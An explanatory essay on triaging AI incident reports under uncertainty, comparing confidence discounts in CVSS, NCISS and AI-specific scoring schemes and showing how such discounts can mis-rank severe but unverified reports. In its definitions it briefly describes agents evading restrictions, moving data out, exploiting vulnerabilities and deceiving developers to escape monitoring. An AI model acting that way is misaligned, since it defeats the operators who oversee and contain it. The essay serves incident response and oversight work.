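# Should uncertainty about an AI incident raise or lower its triage priority?

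## What incident triage decides and what can be uncertain

AI incident triage means sorting reports of harmful or unintended behaviour by AI systems to decide which to deal with first. It resembles triage in an emergency department, where staff rank patients by urgency before they have a full diagnosis. AI developers, government agencies and public databases receive these reports, and many arrive incomplete, in forms such as a user's complaint, an automated alert, a news story or a screenshot. The people sorting them have to decide whether missing facts should raise or lower a report's priority.

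### Incidents and near misses

An AI incident is an event in which the behaviour or use of an AI system caused harm, allegedly caused harm, or broke the limits set for the system. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recently defined incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that pursue a task by taking their own actions through software tools. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published in October, is voluntary guidance for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, which the agencies call "super intelligence", or SI. They define an "SI control incident" as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant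 uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator uses to limit the task or maintain human oversight. An occurrence can meet this definition even if it affects nobody outside the organisation. A "near-miss" is an occurrence that stopped short of a control incident but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. According to NSA's announcement of the guidance (2026), agents in a control incident may, for example, bypass restrictions to reach unauthorised systems, move sensitive data to places where it should not go, or exploit a vulnerability to gain access.

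In this definition, "uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act as it did. If someone hid a malicious instruction in a web page and the agent obeyed it, the agencies count the action as instructed and do not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. Two events can therefore look identical from outside but belong to different categories, and often nobody knows the fact that separates them on the day the report comes in. In slides from May 2026, NIST had proposed a related distinction between attacks on AI systems and harm that results from an AI system's misuse or malfunction.

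*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares other definitions and finds that they differ mainly over harm that has not happened yet. The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" mostly by realised harm, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and excludes near misses. California's law on frontier AI covers some events before any harm occurs, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system. A screenshot of an agent bypassing its restrictions might qualify for the database, qualify under California's law only if further facts held, and fall outside the AI Act's definition.

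### Who receives reports, and why they rank them early

Most reports go first to the organisation that built or runs the system. Automatic monitors produce many of them, but people do too. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of production incidents in generative AI cloud services in which humans had reported 38.3%. Governments receive a narrower range of reports. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes European rules under which serious incidents with high-risk systems go to national authorities, while those involving the most capable general-purpose models go to the EU's AI Office. In California, reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and New York's reporting law takes effect in 2027. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026. The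 public databases work mainly from news stories and submissions. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters that still need clarifying.

None of these recipients can give every report full attention at once. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), the institute's general guide for computer security teams, advises against handling incidents in order of arrival because resources are limited. CISA revised its cyber incident form partly to help analysts prioritise incoming reports, according to Pogorelec's *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (2026).

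Waiting for the facts before ranking an incident can give the harm time to grow. NIST observes that the signs of an attack may become more obvious at a later stage, when its impact and scope may be much larger. Legal deadlines can shorten the time further. The AI Act allows two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten to report a death, and California allows 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. NIST therefore tells teams to apply their criteria to the "known and assumed characteristics" of an event, which means acting partly on guesses.

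The same guide calls for a preliminary review to verify that an incident has occurred before anyone estimates its severity and urgency. That order works well when verifying takes minutes. But if a team has forty unverified reports and verifying each takes days, it has to rank them before verifying any, to decide which to verify first.

### The decisions a report can lead to

"Responding" to a report covers several different acts, and doubt about the facts does not weigh on them equally.

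Investigating an incident means finding out what happened, in what order and why. It takes staff time but seldom hurts anyone if the report proves false. Teams investigate to resolve uncertainty, so a team that already knows every relevant fact gains nothing by investigating.

Containing an incident means restricting, pausing or shutting down the system. NIST, NSA and CISA want organisations to be able to block or terminate an agent's activity quickly when they detect an incident or a near miss. An unnecessary shutdown takes a working service away from the people who rely on it, but delaying a necessary one lets harm continue. The evidence needed depends largely on how long the measure lasts. NIST distinguishes between an emergency workaround that a team must remove within hours, a temporary one lasting two weeks, and a permanent fix. Evidence too weak to justify withdrawing a product permanently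 may be enough to justify pausing it for an hour.

Notifying means telling affected people, regulators, business partners or the public. A warning is hard to take back, and a false one can damage a company or frighten its users. But a notice can include uncertain facts if it marks them as uncertain. In the reporting template that Sidhu and colleagues propose, reporters mark dates, numbers of people affected and economic damage as known, estimated or unknown. Under the European Commission's draft templates, the first report needs only the likely cause, and the final report gives the definitive one. Missing facts are therefore a reason to word the notice carefully, but not necessarily to delay it.

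Recording a severity means writing down how bad the harm is, or would be if the report is true. After the emergency, analysts use this entry to compare incidents and track trends. Severity is different from priority, which is the report's place in the queue. A possible catastrophe supported by very weak evidence may have a high severity but a middling priority, while a small fault that is spreading quickly and takes one command to stop may deserve attention first. Some scoring schemes blur the two by applying a confidence discount, which lowers the severity score when the evidence is weak. NIST, NSA and CISA ask organisations to establish severity scoring for both control incidents and near misses, but they list incident severity scores among their own future work.

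NIST's example factors for ranking incidents are the criticality of the asset, the effects on functions and data, the stage of the activity, the character of the attacker and the ease of recovery. They don't include the strength of the evidence, so a team that follows the list needs its own rule for an unconfirmed report that would score high on every factor if true.

### What may be uncertain

A report can leave it unclear whether the event happened. A screenshot may be forged, or it may show a test in which the developers had invited the behaviour.

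It can also leave open whether an AI system caused the event, a judgement known as attribution. In several lawsuits over suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots, the deaths are not in doubt, but the parties dispute what the chatbot contributed. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that attribution is a claim that the harm would not have happened without the system's behaviour. They warn that it may be impossible to determine whether this is true, even with the developer's help.

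The mechanism of an incident may be unclear even when its cause is known. For example, logs may prove that an agent deleted a customer's files, but the reason could be an ambiguous instruction, an instruction planted by someone else, a faulty tool or a goal the agent picked up in training. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) found that public incident databases lack the activity logs, system details and tool information an analyst would need to tell these explanations apart. Outsiders can usually do little more than sort incidents into broad classes.

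The amount of harm can be uncertain by a factor of ten even when it is clear that harm occurred. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm among US users. They found 12 matching entries for 2025 and estimated that these represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. Some entries described one person, while others relied on statements about a whole user base.

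Finally, it may be unclear whether the harm is continuing. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty components entered the process, and hard to say when the harm ended, since many children had gone into foster care. Sidhu and colleagues note that even an "end date" on a form can mislead, because people may continue to suffer harm after engineers fix the system.

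These gaps affect different decisions. Whether harm is continuing matters a great deal for containment but very little for judging the severity of what has already happened. The mechanism matters a great deal for a lasting repair and for deciding whether an event was "uninstructed", but an operator can pause an agent without knowing the mechanism. Doubt about whether anything happened affects every decision, but affects the decision to investigate least. Paeth and colleagues describe logs that never captured the relevant inputs, or that someone corrupted or destroyed, so some questions stay open however thoroughly a team investigates.

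### Low probability and low evidence confidence

"We aren't sure about this report" can mean that the event probably did not happen, which is a statement about probability, or that the team has little evidence, which limits its evidence confidence. Evidence confidence is how well supported a judgement is, whatever that judgement may be.

Suppose a commuter has taken the same train 1,000 times and it has been late 50 times, so she puts the chance of a late train tomorrow at 5%. A new bus line opens on her street, and she guesses 5% for a late bus too, knowing only how buses in her city tend to run. New evidence would change her bus estimate much more than her train estimate. One more late train raises the train estimate from 5% to about 5.1%. If her guess about the bus has the weight of only 20 remembered trips, one of them late, a single late bus raises that estimate to about 9.5%. She has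 high confidence in the train estimate and low confidence in the bus estimate, although she considers both delays unlikely.

Treating "there is little evidence" as "it probably did not happen" is a harmful mistake. Missing evidence counts against a report only if the evidence would probably have turned up had the report been true. A user who sends a screenshot without logs may not have had access to the logs, in which case their absence is almost no evidence about what the agent did. Mengesha and colleagues list treating sparse data as an absence of harm among the basic faults of raw incident counts. They propose grading the evidence separately from the estimate. Direct measurement by an authoritative source gets the best grade, while combinations of partial sources and expert judgement get lower ones. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts cannot agree, the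 analyst gives no estimate.

### Three reports in one queue

In an invented example, a small team has three reports to triage and measures harms and costs in the same units.

| Report | What the team has | Harm if real | Probability | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A confirmed minor failure | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| B | One unverified screenshot of an agent evading its limits | 1,000 | Best guess 5%, plausible range 0.1% to 20% | 50 |
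| C | A familiar type of failure | 100 | Known to be 50% | 50 |

Expected harm is the harm if the report is real multiplied by the probability that it is real, which gives 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 for B and 100 × 0.5 = 50 for C. A full response to any one report costs 60 and averts all of its harm. An investigation costs 5 and reveals whether the report is real, and the team can still make the full response afterward if needed. In practice, however, investigations take time while harm may be growing, and some end without an answer.

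On the best guesses, a full response isn't justified for any of the three incidents, because its cost of 60 exceeds their expected harms of 10 and 50. B and C have the same expected harm, but the evidence for their probabilities differs. The 50% for C is based on a long record of similar failures, about half of which turned out to be real. The 5% for B is someone's guess about a picture, and the expected harm could be as low as 1 (if the probability is 0.1%) or as high as 200 (if it is 20%). Decision theorists call this uncertainty about the probability "ambiguity".

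The range for B spans a factor of 200, so wide that an analyst applying Mengesha and colleagues' rule to this one report would not give a figure. They designed the rule for studying trends, where "unclassifiable" is an acceptable finding. A triage team can't leave a report unclassified, because an unranked report stays in the queue, and if the screenshot is genuine, the agent is still running.

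## Scoring schemes that lower severity when evidence is weak

A team ranking report B, the unverified screenshot, could score the full harm it describes or lower the score because proof is missing. Some published schemes apply a confidence discount, while others record the doubt in a separate field. One long-established standard for software flaws included a discount for years before dropping it.

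### A discount built for AI incidents

Singh's *Dominant-Harm-Anchored Severity Scoring Engine for AI Incident Classification* describes a formula for scoring AI security incidents, whose last step lowers the severity score when evidence is weak. The document is a technical disclosure, which puts a method on public record so that nobody can patent it. The abstract gives the order of the steps but no numerical weights, and it reports no trials on real incidents.

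The calculation starts from the worst harm. An incident may involve several dimensions of harm, each with a weight, and the heaviest becomes the base. The analyst adds up the other weights, halves the sum and adds the result to the base, up to a fixed maximum. If w₁ is the heaviest weight, the harm score is

w₁ + the smaller of ½(w₂ + w₃ + …) and the maximum.

The maximum stops a long list of minor harms from adding up to the score of one severe harm.

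The analyst then adds circumstances specific to the type of attack, which Singh calls contexts. The analyst sorts them from largest to smallest, and each contributes half as much as the one before, so together they add less than twice the first. The scheme also caps each context and the total.

The third step scales the score by reach. Singh has one multiplier for the number of people affected and another for the "blast radius", or how far the damage spreads, and uses only the larger. An incident that spreads widely usually affects many people too, so multiplying by both would partly count the same thing twice.

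The last step is the discount. It depends on attribution confidence, the status of the investigation and the quality of the evidence, and it can lower the score but never raise it. If "factor" has its usual meaning of a multiplier, the whole formula is

score = (harm + contexts) × larger reach multiplier × confidence factor,

where the confidence factor is at most 1. The result then falls into one of five severity levels.

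The three inputs to the discount overlap. When a report arrives, the evidence is usually thin and the attribution is a guess, largely because nobody has investigated the incident yet. Singh avoids double counting reach, but the abstract describes no similar safeguard against double counting uncertainty.

Investigation status causes a further problem because it depends on the team's own work. If the team investigates reports in order of score, an uninvestigated report gets a low score, so it waits longer, and its score stays low while it waits.

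Singh does include a safeguard for deciding whether an incident triggers regulatory duties, which also depends on the score. The decision has a confidence band of high, medium or low, tied to how well the scoring has been calibrated, and a human must review the case when confidence is low. The formula therefore couldn't dismiss report B on its own as too minor for a regulator. But the safeguard covers the regulatory decision, and the abstract sets no time limit for the review. If reviewers work through cases in order of discounted score, they will reach the most poorly evidenced ones last, possibly after a 24-hour reporting deadline has passed.

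The discount would also last longer for some harms than for others. Singh's companion disclosure, *Cryptographic Hash-Based Incident Deduplication with Architecturally-Separated Acute and Chronic Harm Classification*, tracks sudden and slow harms separately because they differ in how long they take to detect and in the evidence they leave. A slow loss of public trust may never produce evidence as clear as a log of deleted files, so a score that depends on such evidence could stay low indefinitely.

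### Report Confidence in CVSS 3.1

Computer security teams have much longer experience with lowering scores when evidence is weak. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), owned by the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The comparison with incident scoring is imperfect because CVSS scores a weakness that an attacker could use, whereas an incident score covers something that has allegedly happened. But reports of flaws can also be wrong, and until version 4.0 CVSS had a metric for that, called Report Confidence.

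*Report Confidence*, a reference page from CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, defines report confidence as the degree of confidence that a flaw exists and that its known technical details are credible. The multipliers below are from version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). *Towards an open standard for assessing the severity of robot security vulnerabilities* (2018) lists the same multipliers for version 3.0.

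| Value | Meaning | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Detailed reports exist, testers can reproduce the flaw, or the vendor has acknowledged it | 1 |
| Reasonable | Significant details are public and at least one effect is verifiable, but the root cause is not certain | 0.96 |
| Unknown | Reports describe effects that point to a flaw, but its cause is unknown or in dispute | 0.92 |
| Not Defined | The analyst has not chosen a value | 1 |

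According to *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, a page of the US National Vulnerability Database, the analyst multiplies the base score by three factors, then rounds up to one decimal place. The factors are Report Confidence, one for how well developed the known attack code is, and one for whether a fix exists.

For example, a flaw might let anyone on the internet take complete control of a system's data and operation, easily and without an account or help from a user. Its impact is 5.87 and its exploitability is 3.89, which add up to 9.76 and round up to a base score of 9.8. If attack code is widely available and there is no fix, the other two factors are both 1. A report of Unknown confidence then lowers the score to 9.8 × 0.92 = 9.016, which rounds up to 9.1. The flaw is still "critical" after the discount, since that category starts at 9.0.

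A small discount can change a flaw's severity category. If the same flaw only let an attacker crash the system, its base score would be 7.5, which is "high". Multiplying by 0.92 lowers the score to 6.9, the top of "medium". An organisation that repairs high-rated flaws within a week and medium-rated ones within a month would then leave this one open three weeks longer because the report was vague.

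Still, the discount never exceeds 8%, even when there is little confidence that the report is valid. If all three factors take their lowest values, the score is about 80% of its base (0.91 × 0.95 × 0.92 = 0.795). Leaving the confidence rating blank does not lower the score, because Not Defined has the same multiplier as Confirmed, so doubt lowers the score only if an analyst records it.

Version 3.1 gave two reasons for the report confidence metric. A flaw is more urgent when people know for certain that it exists, and the metric also indicates how much technical knowledge would-be attackers have, since a flaw that nobody understands is harder to exploit. The second reason doesn't apply to an AI agent that is already evading its limits, because the agent can continue whether or not anyone outside understands how.

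### Why FIRST retired the metric

FIRST dropped Report Confidence in version 4.0, released in November 2023. Its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains the change only with the note "usually C", for Confirmed, beside the metric's name. *All You Need Is Exploit Maturity* (2023), a review of the draft by the security company Finite State, gives the likely meaning, which is that FIRST dropped the metric because analysts almost always gave it the same value. Confirmed multiplies the score by 1, so scoring the metric added work and almost never changed how vulnerabilities ranked.

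This practical reason doesn't show that discounting weak reports is a mistake. Analysts probably chose Confirmed so often because they usually score a flaw after someone has verified it. AI incident triage happens before verification, so a confidence field would vary widely between reports. The discount also had little chance to influence published scores, because NVD provides only base scores and leaves the metrics that change over time to its users.

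Version 4.0's treatment of missing information is more relevant to triage. The standard still has a metric, Exploit Maturity, for whether attackers are exploiting a flaw. According to the specification, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), an analyst without reliable intelligence should leave this metric at Not Defined, and the calculation then treats the flaw as if attacks had already occurred, "assuming the worst case". The metric lowers the score only if intelligence shows no reported attacks and no public tools that make attacks easier. The score falls further if the intelligence also shows no public attack code.

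So the standard lets an analyst lower the score after looking for evidence and finding none, but not when the analyst has been unable to look. Under the same rule, an AI incident team could lower report B's score only after searching complete logs and finding no trace of the agent's evasion.

FIRST extended this approach to other metrics left blank. If an organisation did not state how badly it needed an affected system to stay secure, version 3.1 used a neutral default of Medium. Version 4.0 uses High. The drawback is that a team with no threat intelligence will see many high scores and have little basis for choosing between them. In the user guide, FIRST acknowledges complaints that many base scores are too high and offers threat intelligence as the way to reduce them.

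### Blank fields in the US incident score

The US government's National Cyber Incident Scoring System (NCISS) rates events, so it is closer to AI incident triage than CVSS is. Under CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, agencies are to receive a risk rating within one hour of a report, which leaves little time to establish facts. The rating uses eight attributes: the effect on functions, the effect on information, how recoverable the damage is, the observed activity, where it was observed, who the attacker is, how far other sectors depend on the victim, and the potential impact. CISA does not expect the reporting agency to supply the last three.

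*Cyber Incident Classification in the OSCE Region*, which covers the area of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, describes a scheme in which each answer has a score and each attribute has a weight. The analyst multiplies each score by the attribute's weight and adds the results to get a number from 0 to 100, which determines the incident's priority level.

A weighted average needs a number for every attribute, including those nobody has assessed. In US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo*, a public reference version of the calculator, an attribute counts as 0 until the user selects an option for it. According to the page, the score will not be accurate until every attribute has a selection. The demo's settings are illustrative and differ from those the government uses internally.

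In an invented case, all eight attributes have equal weight, and the five that the victim can report each score 80. The overall score depends heavily on what the analyst does with the other three:

| Treatment of the three blanks | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Count them as 0 | 50 |
| Average only the five known attributes | 80 |
| Assume the worst, 100 each | 87.5 |

Counting blanks as 0 acts as an unintended confidence discount. The warning on the demo page guards against this only for people who read it. If the 50 is copied into a spreadsheet without the warning, nobody can tell whether it comes from an unfinished assessment of a serious incident or a finished assessment of a moderate one.

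### Confidence in a separate field

Public databases of AI incidents record doubt without lowering the severity. Paeth and colleagues describe a classification system for the AI Incident Database called Goals, Methods, and Failures, which analysts had applied to 188 incidents. It records what an AI system was for, how it worked and what technical fault caused the failure. Because most entries depend on incomplete news reports, analysts attach "confidence modifiers" that separate what is known from what is likely or possible. An analyst can mark a cause as suspected without changing the harm recorded in the entry.

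The MIT AI Incident Tracker, which analyses the same database, takes a similar approach with numbers. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how the tracker's language model summarises each incident, identifies the reported harms and classifies the risks. In a separate step, the model rates the severity of each harm from a structured list that leaves out the original reports' commentary, which had led to errors. The tracker also gives each incident a confidence rating, based on whether the reports contained enough information to classify it reliably, but doesn't multiply severity by confidence.

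Spot checks suggested that around 20% of incidents had a severity rating that differed from a human's by one or two points. Some disagreements were much larger, and Mylius could trace some of these to sparse or inconsistent reports. Thin evidence therefore makes severity ratings less accurate. Lowering the ratings of poorly documented incidents would correct this only if those ratings tended to be too high. If the errors went both ways, it would correct some ratings and make others worse. Mylius doesn't report whether the ratings were higher or lower than the human ones.

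Even with separate fields, a scale can lower severity when evidence is missing. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* rates severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) in each of ten categories of harm, and "negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. An incident in which investigators looked for a privacy breach and found none therefore gets the same rating as one in which nobody looked. This does limited damage in a catalogue of past events, but in a triage queue it would repeat the problem of counting blanks as 0.

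Keeping severity and confidence separate also preserves information that is lost when they are multiplied. A discounted score of 2.7 could mean a severity of 9 with a confidence factor of 0.3, or a severity of 3 with a factor of 0.9. The first incident may need urgent investigation, while the second is a minor fault that the team already understands fairly well. Anyone who has both numbers can still calculate the product later.

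A stricter alternative to a discount is a check that a report must pass before anyone scores it. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, a proposal on the online forum LessWrong, first checks whether AI was a causal factor. It then looks for a few triggers, including the theft of a model's weights and a developer's loss of control over a system. If one is present, the proposal calls for immediate escalation, even before anyone has confirmed harm, because there is little time to intervene. Doubt about harm therefore doesn't delay the response to these events, but doubt about whether AI was a cause still can.

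### Multiplying a logarithmic score

The size of a discount depends on the scale as well as on the factor. Many kinds of harm range from trivial to enormous, so designers often compress them into a short scale on which each step stands for a several-fold increase. Suppose the team from the earlier example uses

score = 3 × log₁₀(harm).

Each tenfold increase in harm adds 3 points, so report A, with a harm of 10, scores 3, report B, with 1,000, scores 9, and report C, with 100, scores 6. The team then multiplies each score by a confidence factor, which is 1 for A (the confirmed failure), 0.3 for B (the screenshot) and 0.8 for C (the familiar type of failure).

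| Report | Score | Confidence factor | Discounted score | Harm that score implies | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 7.9 | 50 |
| C | 6 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 39.8 | 50 |

Report B falls from first place to last, behind a confirmed but minor failure. Multiplying its score by 0.3 reduces the harm by much more than 70%, because the new score of 2.7 corresponds to a harm of 7.9 on this scale, about 1/126 of the original. The team's best guess was that the screenshot had a 5% chance of being genuine, which justifies dividing the harm by 20. Dividing by 126 would be right if the chance were about 0.8%, which is within the team's plausible range of 0.1% to 20% but less than a sixth of its best guess.

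The error arises because multiplying a logarithm by a factor c raises the original number to the power c. A harm H becomes Hᶜ, which shrinks it by a factor of H¹⁻ᶜ, so the discount grows with the harm. With c = 0.3, a harm of 10 shrinks 5-fold, a harm of 1,000 shrinks 126-fold, and a harm of 1,000,000 shrinks almost 16,000-fold, to about 63. An unconfirmed report of a disaster with a harm of 1,000,000 would therefore rank below a confirmed harm of 100, even if the report had a 30% chance of being true.

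Choosing a more accurate factor doesn't solve this. If the team multiplied B's score by its actual best guess, 0.05, the result would be 0.45, which cuts the harm about 700-fold. The correct step is to add the logarithm of the probability, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

3 × log₁₀(probability × harm) = 3 × log₁₀(harm) + 3 × log₁₀(probability).

For B, this means subtracting 3.9 from 9, and for C, 0.9 from 6. Both score 5.1, which is consistent with their equal expected harms of 50. A 5% probability always lowers the score by 3.9 points, however large the harm. The team might also want to penalise B because its 5% is only a guess, but that is a separate judgement and should be recorded as a separate number.

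Multiplying by a confidence factor also makes the ranking depend on the unit of measurement. Suppose one unit of harm is worth $10,000 and the team switches to counting in dollars. The harms are now $100,000, $10 million and $1 million, and the scores are 15, 21 and 18. Multiplying by the same confidence factors gives 15, 6.3 and 14.4, so report A now ranks above C. With subtraction, a change of unit shifts every score by the same amount and doesn't change the order.

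Multiplying a severity rating by a probability can lower it too much if the scale is logarithmic, even when its definition includes no logarithm. Suppose each level of a five-level scale represents ten times as much harm as the level below. Multiplying a 5 by 0.4 gives a 2, which is a thousandfold cut, but a 40% probability would justify only a 2.5-fold cut. It is unclear from the abstract whether the weights in Singh's formula are proportional to harm. If they are, multiplying by a probability gives expected harm, and the team only has to choose the right factor. If they are compressed ratings, the formula has this flaw, and the most severe unconfirmed reports are discounted the most.

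The CVSS discount would produce a very different queue. Its lowest multiplier, 0.92, would lower report B's score to 8.28, still well above C's undiscounted 6. That reduces the implied harm only 1.7-fold, a reduction that would suit a screenshot with a 57% chance of being genuine but is far too small for one with a 5% chance. However, CVSS scores are not logarithms of harm. To build version 4.0, FIRST sorted about 15 million possible combinations of metric values into 270 groups, had experts compare the groups by severity, and ranked them with the Elo method used for chess players. The scores therefore show order of severity, and an 8 does not mean twice as much harm as a 4, so multiplying a score by a probability would not give an expected harm.

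## The expected-harm argument for a discount

Discounting may be justified even if a particular discount is badly designed. The best argument for it has two premises: priority should follow expected harm, and a report with weak evidence is less likely to be true. If both hold, the team should handle the better-evidenced of two reports first when they allege the same harm.

### Ranking by expected harm

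The case for the first premise is that ranking by expected harm averts more harm over many reports. Suppose a team has time for ten full responses, each of which averts all the harm of one incident. It has ten confirmed incidents with a harm of 60 units each and ten unconfirmed reports that allege a harm of 100 units each. In the team's experience, about half of such unconfirmed reports are real. If the team ranks by alleged harm, it responds to the unconfirmed reports and averts about 500 units, compared with 600 if it ranks by expected harm and responds to the confirmed incidents.

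The same rule can also put unconfirmed reports first. If each confirmed incident caused only 40 units of harm, the team would avert more harm by responding to the unconfirmed reports, about 500 units instead of 400, even though about half its work would go to false alarms. The rule therefore justifies discounting a report's harm only in proportion to the probability that the report is real.

This simple version assumes that every response takes the same amount of work and averts the same share of the harm. When either assumption is false, the team should rank reports by the harm it expects to avert per hour of work. The rule also needs adjusting if missing a real incident would do more harm than the estimate includes, or if the team can do a quick investigation before the full response. The probability that a report is true still matters in all of these cases.

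### When weak evidence lowers the probability

The second premise is weaker, because missing evidence counts against a report only if a true report would probably have included it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new information, shows how much the missing evidence should count.

Report B, the screenshot, has a 5% chance of being genuine. If the sender is a member of the public, and such senders attach logs to 10% of genuine reports and 2% of false ones, the absence of logs multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.98, and the probability falls from 5% to 4.6%. If the sender is instead an engineer with full access to the system, and such engineers attach logs to 95% of genuine reports and 2% of false ones, the absence of logs multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.98, and the probability falls to about 0.3%. Missing logs therefore justify almost no discount when the sender is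 a member of the public, but a very large one when the sender is an engineer.

A wide range of possible probabilities doesn't justify a discount either. One team might know that exactly 5% of such screenshots are genuine. Another might think there is a 75% chance that the rate is 0.1% and a 25% chance that it is 19.7%. The second team knows much less, but its average estimate is also 5%, so both teams should calculate an expected harm of 50.

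When the amount of harm is uncertain, a best guess can be too low. If the harm is equally likely to be 10, 100 or 1,000, an analyst might enter the middle value, 100, but the expected harm is 370. Discounting the 100 for uncertainty would make the error larger.

The rest of the premise is the empirical claim that reports with weak evidence turn out to be true less often. The reliability of reports can fall a long way. The project behind curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, receives reports of security flaws from the public. According to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimated that one report in six used to describe a real flaw. The figure fell to one in 20 or 30 after people began using AI tools to write reports.

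But these reports looked well evidenced. They were long and written in perfect English. One from May 2025 included a demonstration of the attack and output from a debugger, a program for inspecting running software. The debugger output was fake, and the report described a function that did not exist in curl. A discount for missing attachments would not have lowered this report's rank, but it would have penalised an honest user who sent one accurate paragraph.

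### Pulling a score towards the class average

If a team has records of similar cases, it can use them to correct a doubtful score. Statisticians call the method shrinkage. The best estimate is

w × reported score + (1 − w) × average of similar cases,

where w, between 0 and 1, is the weight the evidence deserves. Perfect evidence has a weight of 1, so the team uses the reported score. Worthless evidence has a weight of 0, so the team uses the average.

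Suppose the evidence for each of two reports deserves a weight of 0.3. The first has an alleged severity of 9, but similar reports have averaged 3 after investigation. The second has an alleged severity of only 4, but similar reports have averaged 7, perhaps because the first person to notice an intrusion usually sees only a small part of it.

| Reported score | Class average | Estimate by shrinkage | Reported score × 0.3 |
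|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 7 | 6.1 | 1.2 |

Shrinkage lowers the first score and raises the second, so the report that sounded milder now ranks higher. When evidence is weak, shrinkage moves the estimate towards the class average, not towards zero. Multiplying by 0.3 matches shrinkage only if the class average is zero, meaning that similar reports almost always turn out to involve no harm. A factor like Singh's, which can only lower scores, cannot make the upward correction required for the second report.

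The weight depends on two spreads. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, derived a formula for cases where true values and errors both follow bell curves:

w = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²).

The weight is 0.5 when the errors are as spread out as the true values, and 0.3 when they are about one and a half times as spread out.

A team that has shrunk an estimate should not then discount it for weak evidence, because that would count the same doubt twice. *The best cause will disappoint you*, by the blogger titotal, describes a similar risk at GiveWell, which ranks charities. GiveWell multiplies the estimated benefit of deworming programmes by 0.13 because the evidence comes almost entirely from follow-ups to one experiment. Titotal thinks a further statistical correction for uncertainty would be a mistake, since the 0.13 already covers part of it. Similarly,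 if the team based its 5% for report B on the share of past screenshots that proved genuine, the figure already includes the discount.

### New failures and the choice of class

To use shrinkage, a team has to decide which past cases are similar to a new report, and a report usually belongs to several classes. Report B is a screenshot from a stranger, and perhaps 2% of those are genuine. It also describes an agent evading its limits, and perhaps 30% of such reports are genuine. If the harm would be 1,000, the expected harm is 20 using the first class and 300 using the second. A full response is worthwhile only if the expected harm exceeds 60, so whether to make one depends on which class the team uses.

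This difficulty grows as the evidence gets weaker, because the class average then makes up more of the estimate. If the report has a weight of 0.3, a reported 9 falls to 4.8 when the class average is 3, but only to 7.6 when it is 7. A new kind of failure is the worst case, since the evidence is poor and nobody has a record of similar cases.

Coverage Critic, a blog that discusses the same problem in charitable giving, argues that Bayesian corrections are often unrealistic where people understand the uncertainty poorly, and that it is a mistake to express all uncertainty as precise probabilities. As titotal points out, an analyst never observes the spread of true values directly, only estimates that mix true differences with errors. Good data would separate the two, but where good data exist, the uncertainty is usually already small. The correction can therefore introduce new errors.

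For incident triage, the objection is strong against any exact figure for w but weaker against the method as a whole, because a team that refuses to choose a class still has to rank the report. Multiplying by a confidence factor also assumes a class average of zero, and for a new failure nobody has evidence for that number either.

The formula for w also gives a reason to discount reports of new types of failure less than reports of familiar ones. Suppose that first reports are typically wrong by 2 points. In a familiar class whose true severities vary by about 1 point, a report gets a weight of 0.2, so a report of 9 in a class averaging 3 leads to an estimate of 4.2. If nobody knows how bad a new type of failure can be, the team should allow for a wider spread. With a spread of 2 points, the weight rises to 0.5 and the estimate to 6. The reports are equally noisy in both cases, but the class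 average is a less reliable guide when severities vary more.

Even a familiar class can change within months. In the April blog post *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg reported that the share of confirmed vulnerabilities had returned to 15% or 16%, with about twice as many reports as the previous year. By October, according to Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026), all of the hundreds of reports curl had recently received involved AI to some extent, but invented flaws had practically disappeared. A maintainer who had learned to distrust AI-written reports in 2025, and still did, would by then have been discounting every report.

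The average also depends on what counts as a true report. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the project assessed 45 alleged vulnerabilities from one scanning tool. It confirmed five of them (11%) and found that another 36 were ordinary bugs, so 91% of the tool's findings pointed to a real defect. An AI incident team could have the same problem if most reports of "deception" described real malfunctions that involved no deception. Treating all of those reports as false would set the class average for harm too low.

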